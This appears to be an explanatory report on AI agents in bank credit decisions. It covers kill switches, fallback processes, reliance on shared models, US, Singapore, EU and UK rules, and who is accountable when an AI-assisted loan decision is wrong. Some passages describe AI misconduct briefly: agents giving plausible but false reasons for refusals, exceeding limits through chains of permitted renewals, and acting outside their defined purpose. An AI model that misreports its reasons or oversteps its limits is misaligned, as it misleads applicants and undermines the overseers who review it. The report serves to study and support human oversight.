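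A bank sometimes needs to switch an agent off. In May 2026, the US technology company Fiserv launched a system that lets banks run and control agents and includes "kill switches". PYMNTS reports that six banks helped build it and that two institutions were testing it in August. A switch for each agent and each tool is more useful than one for the whole system, because a bank will hesitate to stop one agent if it has to shut down all the others too.

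Actions should also stop when the controls fail. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* recommends that a system refuse to act whenever it can't verify the agent's authority, an approval or the quality of the data. LatticeFlow AI's list applies the same principle when no supervisor can be reached. Refusing is nearly always the safe choice for a payment, but it can harm the printer. If the system is down on 30 June, the credit line lapses and the company may be unable to pay its staff.

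The bank needs to define a manual process before the agent fails. Otherwise staff will improvise, and their workaround may have fewer controls than the agent did. The bank might, for example, allow a duty manager to extend any expiring credit line by 14 days, provided she records her reasons and someone enters the extension in the system later. Staff also need to know where the agent stopped, because it may have renewed a line in the loan system without sending the contract, or sent the contract without renewing the line.

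The manual route also needs enough staff. If the bank renews 1,000 loans a month and each takes five hours by hand, it needs about 31 full-time bankers. A bank that has cut the team to 10 can renew only 320 a month, so it should decide in advance which renewals come first. Keeping the digital files, calculators and fixed tests separate from the language model, as Ahmadi Achachlouei's design does, would help. The ordinary automation then still works when the agent is off, and staff lose only the savings that came from the agent.

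### Dependence on a few model suppliers

A bank may have hundreds of agents that all run on the same language model. The World Economic Forum warns that a single weakness in a shared model can then spread across the organisation. An outage could simultaneously stop the agents that write memos, check them and monitor loans. A registry that records which model each agent uses at least lets the bank identify this risk in advance.

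A second supplier offers some protection, but only if the bank has tested its agents on the second model before an outage. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and the substitute might, for example, count grants as ordinary earnings. Keeping two models validated could nearly double the cost of testing, which is easier to justify for an agent that approves or renews loans than for one that summarises news. The bank can also routinely use the second model to check drafts written with the first, though models trained on similar data may share some mistakes.

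No bank can solve by itself the problem of many banks relying on the same model's judgement. If 10 banks use a model that rates haulage companies too favourably, all 10 may lend too much to the same companies, and each bank's records will show an agent working within its limits. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that controls inside each firm therefore need a further layer that governs the exposure firms share. A bank usually doesn't know how many of a borrower's other lenders use the same model.

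## What do financial regulators require of banks that use AI in lending?

Banks that use AI agents in lending have to follow the same laws as other banks, and most of what regulators have added about AI is guidance. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which is binding. Its credit rules cover only the assessment of individuals and don't apply until December 2027.

Guidance still matters, because supervisors can inspect loan files, question managers and act against unsafe lending. If a bank lends $20 million based on a flawed memo, supervisors are unlikely to accept the excuse that no rule mentioned agents.

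### US guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent

In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), often called SR 26-2, describes how a bank should test, approve and monitor the models it relies on. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the same text to national banks, also withdrew its 1997 instructions to examiners on credit scoring.

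Before a bank starts using a scoring model, validators examine its design, data and assumptions as well as its predictions. Models that influence a lot of lending get the most thorough checks.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Suppose a validator finds that the data behind a scoring model don't cover a recession. If the head of lending can ignore this finding, the bank doesn't have effective challenge.

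The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. In a footnote, the agencies explain that these models are new and changing rapidly, and that banks should use their own risk management to determine what controls the models need.

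As a result, only some of the work on a single loan may be in scope. In the example of the manufacturer with the $2 million warehouse charge, an agent reads the accounts, treats the charge as a one-off and sends earnings of $10 million to the bank's scoring model. The model returns a 1.5% chance of default, instead of the 2% it would have returned for earnings of $8 million. The agent then writes the memo. On a natural reading of the footnote, the scoring model is in scope but the agent isn't, though the agencies don't discuss using the two together.

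The guidance also excludes the calculator that divides debt by earnings, because that is simple arithmetic, and a fixed rule that flags a breach of the policy ceiling. Of the four kinds of software that a bank might use on the manufacturer's accounts, the guidance covers only the scoring model in detail, and bankers may understand that one best. Validators can confirm that the model predicts defaults well when the earnings figure is right, but the agent made the most important judgement in this case.

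A careful bank can still include part of the agent's work in model validation. The guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as one source of its risk. If developers built the scoring model on earnings adjusted by analysts, earnings adjusted by an agent are a new kind of input, and validators have good reason to test them. They could run the model twice on 200 old files, once with the analysts' earnings and once with the agent's, and count how often the lending decision changes.

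### Was it right to leave agents out?

The best argument for the exclusion is that detailed guidance would soon be out of date. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, whereas a supplier may replace a language model within months. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, quotes unnamed sources who made this point about AI rulemaking in general. The guidance's process also suits numerical estimates better than credit memos, so a bank that applied it to memos might produce a lot of paperwork and find few errors.

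Critics reply that banks most need help with the technology they understand least. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers now have to work out agentic AI for themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Even Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

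The exclusion could also wrongly encourage banks to replace their scoring models, which are covered by detailed guidance, with agents, which are not. The incentive is weak, though, because the agencies don't criticise banks for departing from the guidance, and banks would still have to manage the agents' risks. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* stresses that the exclusion doesn't remove that obligation.

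Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. That seems right for much of the job, since independent review, a model inventory and testing before launch are as useful for an agent as for a scoring model. But these tools lack a way to judge an agent's choices about what to read and what to leave out.

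In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request seeks views and imposes no duties. It had not appeared in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) by 13 November, seven months later. In late November the FDIC published a request that mentions agentic AI, but this concerns the agency's technology examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, and is not the promised joint request on model risk.

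### What US examiners ask instead

By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks in routine examinations to map where they used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Record. Examiners asked what data the tools could reach, whether the bank could shut them down and who had authority to do so. They also asked how banks supervised their suppliers and the suppliers' subcontractors. One source said AI came up in every examination.

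By October, regulators' questions were more specific to agents. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), also from Reuters, reports that the three federal agencies were asking how banks limit, approve and track what agents do, and whether people remain involved in key decisions. Those questions centred on uses such as cybersecurity, but a bank with a lending agent should expect similar ones.

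On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for examiners that puts many of these questions in writing, in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, adopted after an executive order in October. In *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls the framework the first one specific to AI from a federal bank regulator.

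The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, so it fills part of the gap left in April. It creates no new requirements and mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC (2026) bases it on the principle that controls should get stronger as the consequences of failure get worse, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A basic agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

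The OCC describes four illustrative tiers of risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall in Tier 1 (critical) and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2 (high). A system's tier depends on factors such as how serious and reversible its decisions are, how much autonomy it has, how sensitive its data are, and whether anyone can trace the reasons for its output. The OCC does not require banks to use a particular formula to combine these factors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

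A system that writes corporate credit memos could fit two of the OCC's examples: drafting documents for internal use, which sounds low-risk, and assisting underwriting, which is Tier 2. The higher tier seems correct because a flawed draft can lead to a loan that the bank can't easily take back. A bank that classifies the system as internal drafting because a person signs the memo would be relying heavily on that person's review.

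Examiners may look closely at how people review an AI system's work. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that the OCC distinguishes a human in the loop from a human "on the loop", who watches a system work and can step in. In both cases, clicking a button isn't enough, because the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject what the system does.

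Capacity may be the hardest of these to show. A credit risk manager can have the expertise and seniority to review memos but too many of them to review each one carefully. An examiner could test this by asking for managers' workloads, review times and how often they catch errors. The framework doesn't prescribe that test, but the results would be better evidence than a policy document that says there is a "human in the loop."

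The framework also suggests that banks define an agent's purpose in terms they can test. Mayer Brown notes that examiners may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. In Panchmatia's example, the agent's use of a second database could count as such a failure even if it improved the memo.

Under the framework, a tool approved for internal research may need further review once it begins to affect credit decisions. For example, relationship managers might first use an agent to collect industry news and later paste its conclusions into credit memos.

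The OCC accepts that conventional validation may not be enough when outputs vary, systems change often or the underlying model belongs to another company. It encourages banks to consider contracts that require suppliers to announce important model changes in advance and to let the bank test, restrict or stop the service. These terms would help with the changes in verdict that Han found between model releases, if the bank gets enough notice to rerun its test files. A smaller bank may have trouble getting such terms from a large AI company.

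The framework's force will depend on examiners. Greenberg Traurig points out that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, though the firm still advises them to pay attention to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies to reverse recent policy changes that, in her view, limit examiners' enforcement powers and leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. The framework's list of good questions will achieve less if examiners find it harder to insist on changes.

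The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, published a framework for examining banks' use of AI in September 2026. It contains questions, document requests and an optional worksheet for assessing a single use of AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, measured by number of banks rather than by lending. *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (National Law Review) reports that Alabama will use the framework in examinations from 2027 without creating new duties. A small Alabama bank to which SR 26-2 is barely relevant can therefore still expect an examiner to ask about its agents.

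### Singapore includes agents from the start

Singapore's regulator, MAS, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover every financial institution and every form of AI, so they apply to a credit agent and any scoring model it calls. The guidelines set out what MAS expects, whereas SAFR and the MindForge toolkit are industry documents that banks may draw on. The guidelines aren't law, and a bank that departs from them commits no offence, but MAS can consider whether a bank follows them when it judges how risky that bank is.

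Singapore's AI risk management guidelines apply in two phases. From 7 October 2027, banks should have board and senior management oversight of AI, an inventory of their AI and a way to assess its risks. By 7 October 2028, they should also meet the expectations on testing, monitoring, human oversight, skilled staff and technology. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* both give these dates.

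MAS's November 2025 draft proposed a single 12-month transition, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. The final version gives banks 24 months to meet the more demanding expectations, which include testing and human oversight. DBS bankers will have used their memo writer for about two years before those expectations apply, although the bank already has controls and MAS can ask about them at any time. It is still a little odd that the inventory comes first, because listing a lending agent is of little use until the agent has been tested.

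For the manufacturer's bank, the inventory would record how staff may use the agent, what data it was trained on and who is accountable for it. The risk assessment would consider what happens if the agent performs badly and how much autonomy it has. The draft used impact, complexity and reliance as measures. Reliance is especially useful for assessing an agent that writes memos because it can grow without any change to the software. If reviewers check every adjustment in the first year and hardly any in the third, the bank relies on the agent far more than it did when it first rated the agent's risk.

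The Straits Times reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) asks for stringent scrutiny of AI used in credit decisions, and for more attention to bias where AI could unfairly deny individuals a loan. Lending to companies is also covered, but the concern about unfair refusal is mainly about individuals.

Banks stay accountable for AI that other firms develop, operate or provide. Before using it, they should consider how transparent it is, whether they can explain its results and what they will do if it behaves unexpectedly. If a bank can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, which is hard to do unless the bank has already tested a second model.

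The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents. This seems a better sequence than the American one, because banks know that the general expectations apply while MAS works out the details. The consultation will be most useful if it covers problems specific to agents, which general expectations can miss. For example, an agent can exceed its limit through a series of permitted renewals.

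### The EU's binding rules stop at individuals

The EU's AI Act (2024) attaches legal duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include evaluating the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (people, as opposed to companies) or establishing their credit score, with an exception for detecting fraud. An agent that assesses a mortgage applicant is therefore likely to be high-risk, while one that assesses a manufacturing company is not, regardless of the size of the loan.

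Whether an AI system used for small business lending counts as high-risk depends on whether it assesses a natural person. A baker who trades under her own name is a natural person, but a company she forms is not. Many small companies can borrow only if a director promises to repay the loan personally, and an agent that also evaluates the director's finances would probably be assessing a natural person. A bank that uses one agent for all small business loans might find it simplest to treat the whole system as high-risk.

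A bank can't easily avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk class by having its agent only prepare files and leaving the final decision to a person. The Act exempts some systems that perform a preparatory or narrow procedural task, but not any that profile individuals. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as someone's financial situation, which is most of what a consumer credit agent does.

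The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. The Act also requires that they be enabled to remain aware of automation bias.

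A bank that deploys an AI system in lending must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before the bank first uses a system to assess individuals' credit, it must also consider how the system could affect their fundamental rights. A refused applicant may be entitled to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

A bank that buys a general language model and turns it into an agent that assesses consumers has the duties of both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. It has to document and test a system whose most important component it didn't build and may not be able to inspect.

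These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The European Commission had argued for a delay partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. That is a fair reason, since a bank can't sensibly build an agent to an unfinished standard. But the delay means consumers wait another 16 months for protections written with AI in mind, although data protection and consumer credit law apply in the meantime.

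The start date matters less for agents than for older software. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is subject to them only after its design changes significantly. A bank could leave an old scorecard unchanged for years, but an agent's language model may change several times a year, and banks will need to know whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

EU supervision also covers corporate lending. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) apply to loans to both consumers and companies. Under the guidelines, banks that use automated models in credit decisions should understand the models' assumptions and limits and make sure others can trace and audit the results. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply, so the guidelines are more binding than SR 26-2 but less binding than the AI Act.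 They are the more relevant document for a corporate memo writer.

### The UK relies on its existing principles

The United Kingdom has no AI law for lenders. Its most relevant document is a set of model risk management principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA published them in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They set out what the PRA expects of banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, including the largest British lenders.

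The PRA's principles cover similar ground to the American guidance, including independent validation, but they define a model more broadly. Under the PRA's definition, a model can take in qualitative information and produce qualitative results, whereas the American definition requires a quantitative estimate. A British supervisor could plausibly treat an agent that writes credit memos as a model, while an American one would cite the exclusion. But the PRA's definition does require a quantitative method, so a bank might dispute whether such an agent qualifies.

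In a report on AI in financial services, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this on 1 April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed out that the 2023 principles were written to include factors relevant to AI. She also described two meetings in which the PRA had discussed explainability, validation and monitoring with the chief risk officers of large firms.

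Her letter describes a lot of work by the Bank, but it doesn't fully answer the committee. Much of that work is surveys, round tables and analysis, and none of it is a new rule on AI in lending. She is right that the industry supports the flexible approach, but that is unsurprising. A stronger defence is that the Bank found generative and agentic AI weren't yet being used in a way that threatened the whole financial system, though it warned that this could change quickly.

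The committee also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Regulators could then oversee those companies directly, not only through the banks that buy from them. Breeden wrote that the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not designated any companies.

As Breeden describes it, this regime deals with failures and disruptions at the supplier. It would help little if a shared model kept running but assessed the same borrowers incorrectly at many banks.

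The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of public and private experts, is studying how AI moves into uses that matter more for financial stability, such as credit risk assessment. The group planned to report in 2026. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has also asked for more work on AI agents, but focused on payments and financial markets. Lending seems to be a lower priority, perhaps because bad loans cause damage slowly.

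The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, published the Mills Review in June 2026. In it, Sheldon Mills argues that the nature of the risk changes as AI moves "from recommending to acting". Harm that once stayed within one firm can then spread through the system, according to CIO Dive. An agent that only recommends loans could also spread harm this way if bankers nearly always accept its advice. According to the review, the FCA will monitor the move to autonomous AI, strengthen its oversight of the whole system and use agents in its own supervision. The review sets out the FCA's direction and places no new duties on banks.

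### The rules side by side

The table assumes one agent that writes credit memos on companies and another that assesses individuals.

| Document | Status | Applies from | Agent for company loans | Agent for loans to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Guidance that the agencies don't enforce | April 2026 | Out of scope, but a scoring model it calls is in scope | Same |
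| US OCC framework | Aid for examiners of national banks | November 2026 | Probably Tier 2, as assisted underwriting | Tier 1 if it decides in real time |
| Singapore's MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations | October 2027 and October 2028 | In scope | In scope, with more attention to unfair refusals |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | 2 December 2027 | Not high-risk, unless it also assesses a person such as a guarantor | High-risk |
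| UK model risk principles | Supervisory expectations for banks with approved capital models | May 2024 | Arguably in scope | Arguably in scope |

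## Who is accountable when a lending decision made with AI is wrong?

The bank is nearly always accountable. Nobody can sue, fine or dismiss an AI agent, and regulators treat its output as the work of the bank that uses it. It is less clear how much blame also falls on the employee who approved the decision, the senior manager above them and the AI supplier. The borrower may also have trouble finding out that anything went wrong.

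### Two wrong decisions

Suppose a nurse applies for a $12,000 car loan. She earns $2,400 every two weeks, or $5,200 a month, but the lender's AI agent misreads her payslips and enters $2,400 as her monthly income in a credit scoring model. Her score falls below the cut-off. The agent then drafts a refusal letter that gives her slightly high credit card balance as the reason, and a loan officer approves it. The nurse pays off the card, applies again and is refused again.

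At another bank, a furniture maker asks for a $10 million loan. In its memo, the agent calculates that the loan would bring the company's debt to $15 million, which is 3.0 times its earnings of $5 million and within the policy limit of 3.5. But the agent missed a $7 million loan disclosed in a note to the accounts, so debt would actually be 4.4 times earnings. A credit risk manager approves the new loan. The company fails 14 months later and the bank loses $6 million.

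The nurse is harmed by her lender's mistake and may never learn of it. The furniture maker disclosed the debt and got the money it asked for, so its bank can't accuse it of hiding anything and has to absorb the loss. Laws on borrowers' rights therefore mostly help people like the nurse. In the furniture maker's case, the dispute will be over who inside the bank, or which supplier, should have caught the missing $7 million.

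### The stated reason has to be the real one

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and entitles a refused applicant to the reasons, which the lender gives in an adverse action notice. Under official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

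The nurse's letter breaks that rule. She does have a card balance, but her application failed because of her recorded income. If the letter had given her income as the reason, she would probably have suspected a mistake and sent her payslips again. But even a truthful notice can lack detail, because a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The letter could cite "insufficient income" without mentioning the $2,400.

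The duty falls on the lender. The nurse can sue it for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, while the loan officer is unlikely to owe her anything personally. The lender's one possible defence is that Regulation B, which implements the Act, excuses an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error in a notice if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A lender that let a language model write its reasons and never tested them would have trouble using this defence.

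A language model can easily give a false reason for a refusal. If someone asks it why the lender refused the nurse, it will write an explanation that fits her file, such as a high card balance. But it has no record of what lowered her score unless the system gives it the scoring model's result factor by factor. An agent that made the recommendation itself has much the same weakness, because it writes its explanation afterwards.

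The lender can look for the actual reason by rerunning the application with one fact changed. If the system still refuses the nurse with a card balance of zero but approves her with an income of $5,200, her recorded income was the reason. A scoring model needs only one rerun per fact, while an agent needs several. This method can miss facts that matter only in combination, but unlike asking the agent for its reasons, it tests what the system does. The safest design is probably to have ordinary software choose the reasons from the scoring result and to use the language model, at most, to word them.

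Federal guidance used to spell out how this applies to AI. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. At the same time, it withdrew a related circular on lenders that copy reasons from the sample refusal forms, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

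The withdrawals removed the agency's explanation of the law but did not change the law, so a lender still has to give accurate reasons, however complicated its model is.

ECOA covers business credit as well as consumer credit, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). But a company with revenue above $1 million generally gets written reasons only if it asks for them. If the bank had refused the furniture maker's loan because of a debt that didn't exist, the company would have had to request the reasons to discover the error.

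### Federal discrimination law is now narrower

A lender can discriminate without considering race. For example, its model might give lower scores to applicants whose college has a high rate of loan defaults, when Black applicants are more likely to have attended such colleges. Lawyers call this "disparate impact", which means that a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others.

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, stating that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) says this eliminates a tool for finding unintended bias. But an agency's reading of a statute doesn't bind the courts, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether they will agree. Mortgages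 also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 does allow disparate impact claims.

Treating people differently because of their race remains illegal under ECOA, and some of the AI bias researchers have found looks more like this kind of discrimination. In the mortgage experiments by Bowen and colleagues, the models gave different recommendations when only the applicant's race changed. A lender whose agent did the same would struggle to call its policy neutral, although courts haven't settled what counts as unequal treatment when no one intended it.

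An agent's behavior can be hard to classify as either disparate treatment or disparate impact. If it questions deposits from senders with Chinese names, it isn't using the applicant's own national origin, but some groups will face far more questions than others. A discrimination claim over this would probably have to rely on disparate impact, so it is now weaker at the federal level.

### What Massachusetts enforced against Earnest

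States can still act under their own laws. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student loan company Earnest over its use of AI, relying largely on the state's existing consumer protection law (Metrey, 2025, *No AI Law?*). Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but denied the allegations.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how a lender can give applicants false reasons for a refusal even when people choose the reasons. Earnest's employees who refused an applicant picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu left out some factors that Earnest's models used, such as the default rate at the applicant's college, so employees sometimes picked another reason from the menu instead. Later, Earnest used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused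 the applicant, with no insight into how it had reached that decision.

The loan officer handling the nurse's application is in the same position. She can check that the letter is polite and the card balance is real, but her screen doesn't show what lowered the score.

The Attorney General also objected to how Earnest's staff used their discretion. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the models without recording why, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest then designed another model at least partly to replicate those decisions. A bank that trains an agent on its past credit files could likewise copy its bankers' inconsistencies, and human review wouldn't protect the bank if the reviewers' own decisions were the problem.

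Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions and can validate every reason it gives in a notice. It must also test its models each year for unfair outcomes and keep records of its decisions for four years. The requirement for interpretable models would be the hardest for an agent to meet, because nobody can yet read the reasons for a large language model's output directly from its workings. A lender under similar terms could have an agent collect payslips, but it would struggle to justify letting the agent make the credit decision.

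The allegations about false reasons seem more likely to hold up under the 2026 rule than the one about college default rates. They rest on notice requirements that the rule doesn't appear to change, whereas the default-rate allegation relies on disparate impact. But Massachusetts also called the use of default rates an unfair practice under its own law, so it could make that argument again without relying on ECOA.

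### When a score counts as the decision

European law gives the nurse a different right, which is to challenge some fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lender can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the nurse ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

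A lender might try to avoid all this by buying the score from another company and having an employee formally sign off on the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighted the information behind it, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

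The court asked whether the score itself met the three conditions in Article 22. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated, and it affected her significantly because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore counts as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

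Under this reasoning, the banker's involvement doesn't make the score any less automated, but it matters to the later question of whether the score has a significant effect. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling similarly, saying that humans may have taken part but followed the score nearly every time. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that whether a score is a "decision" was the least obvious of the three conditions, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved.

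The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because the agency wouldn't have to explain its score and the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

### The explanation a European borrower can demand

A second case settled much of what that explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of its ruling, states that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, but it may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

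The bank could tell the nurse, for example, "We recorded your income as $2,400 a month, and at $3,900 we would have approved the loan." This is much more useful than "insufficient income" because she would spot the mistake at once.

The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which is very close to the wording of the American commentary. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the actual result of its profiling and the result it gave the customer. A plausible but inaccurate explanation of a refusal from an AI agent would meet neither the EU nor the US requirement.

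If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it has to show that part to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

### Does a signature make it a human decision?

Suppose an agent writes a two-page assessment of the nurse that recommends refusal, and a loan officer reads it and signs. The SCHUFA reasoning seems to apply fairly well here. A recommendation to refuse resembles a decision at least as much as a probability does, and the agent wrote it without human involvement. If officers almost always follow such recommendations, the draft significantly affects the nurse before anyone signs it.

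There are two good arguments against this. The gap that worried the court is smaller here because the bank both runs the agent and makes the decision, so the nurse can demand an explanation from one company that has all the information. A draft also gives the officer more to disagree with than a score. She can check an income figure against the payslips, but can do little with a score of 540 except accept or ignore it. A court could therefore limit the SCHUFA ruling to scores from outside agencies, or treat a carefully reviewed draft as a human decision.

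A bank could test whether its loan officers judge applications for themselves by giving them 100 old applications, half with a draft that recommends approval and half with one that recommends refusal, assigned at random. If the officers approve 46 of 50 in the first group and 5 of 50 in the second, the drafts are determining the decisions, even though the officers sign them. If they approve 31 and 27, they are probably judging the applications for themselves. The bank could learn more from this test than from how often officers agree with the agent, because a low override rate doesn't prove careless review.

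EU regulators took a similar position before SCHUFA in their 2017 guidelines, which required human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", according to Rijo. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider package. Those changes were still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

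The GDPR protects people, not companies, so these protections don't extend to the furniture maker. Article 22 applies to a credit memo on a company only to the extent that the memo also assesses a person, such as a director who guarantees the loan.

### The UK now permits more, with a test for human involvement

Britain changed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) reports that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A lender can now refuse a loan automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless it uses especially sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a person intervene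 if she asks.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the definition could change without a new Act.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is more specific about what the reviewer needs: the authority to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's limits. She must also consider the relevant data herself, and do so for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

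This affects review by exception, which makes economic sense for small loans. Under the draft, a decision on a consumer application that no person looks at counts as solely automated. The bank can still work this way, but it needs to provide the safeguards to all those applicants and have enough staff to answer the ones who object.

In October 2026 the ICO set out how it expects to apply the law to AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that organisations must assess the whole chain of an agent's work, and that human input at one point isn't necessarily meaningful. In the nurse's case, a person approved the letter, but nobody looked at the step where the agent misread her payslips.

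The ICO's position on agents could still develop, since it was collecting evidence until 20 November. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) says that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't due to take effect until 2027.

### The person who signed, and the person in charge

At the furniture maker's bank, the first person to come under suspicion is the credit risk manager who approved the loan. Suppose she had 12 memos to review that day, with 40 minutes for each. To find the $7 million loan, she would have had to read the notes to the accounts, but she had time for little more than the memo. Her name is still on the approval, and the bank can truthfully say that a qualified person made the decision.

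A human reviewer can be held responsible for an AI lending decision without having the time to do the work or the power to refuse it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The worry is that banks will keep human reviewers partly so that someone can take the blame.

Defenders of named approval can reply that things would be worse without it. An officer who knows she may have to explain a loan in two years has a reason to ask awkward questions before approving it. If nobody signs, a $6 million loss is treated as a system error, and the people who could have prevented it have less reason to change anything.

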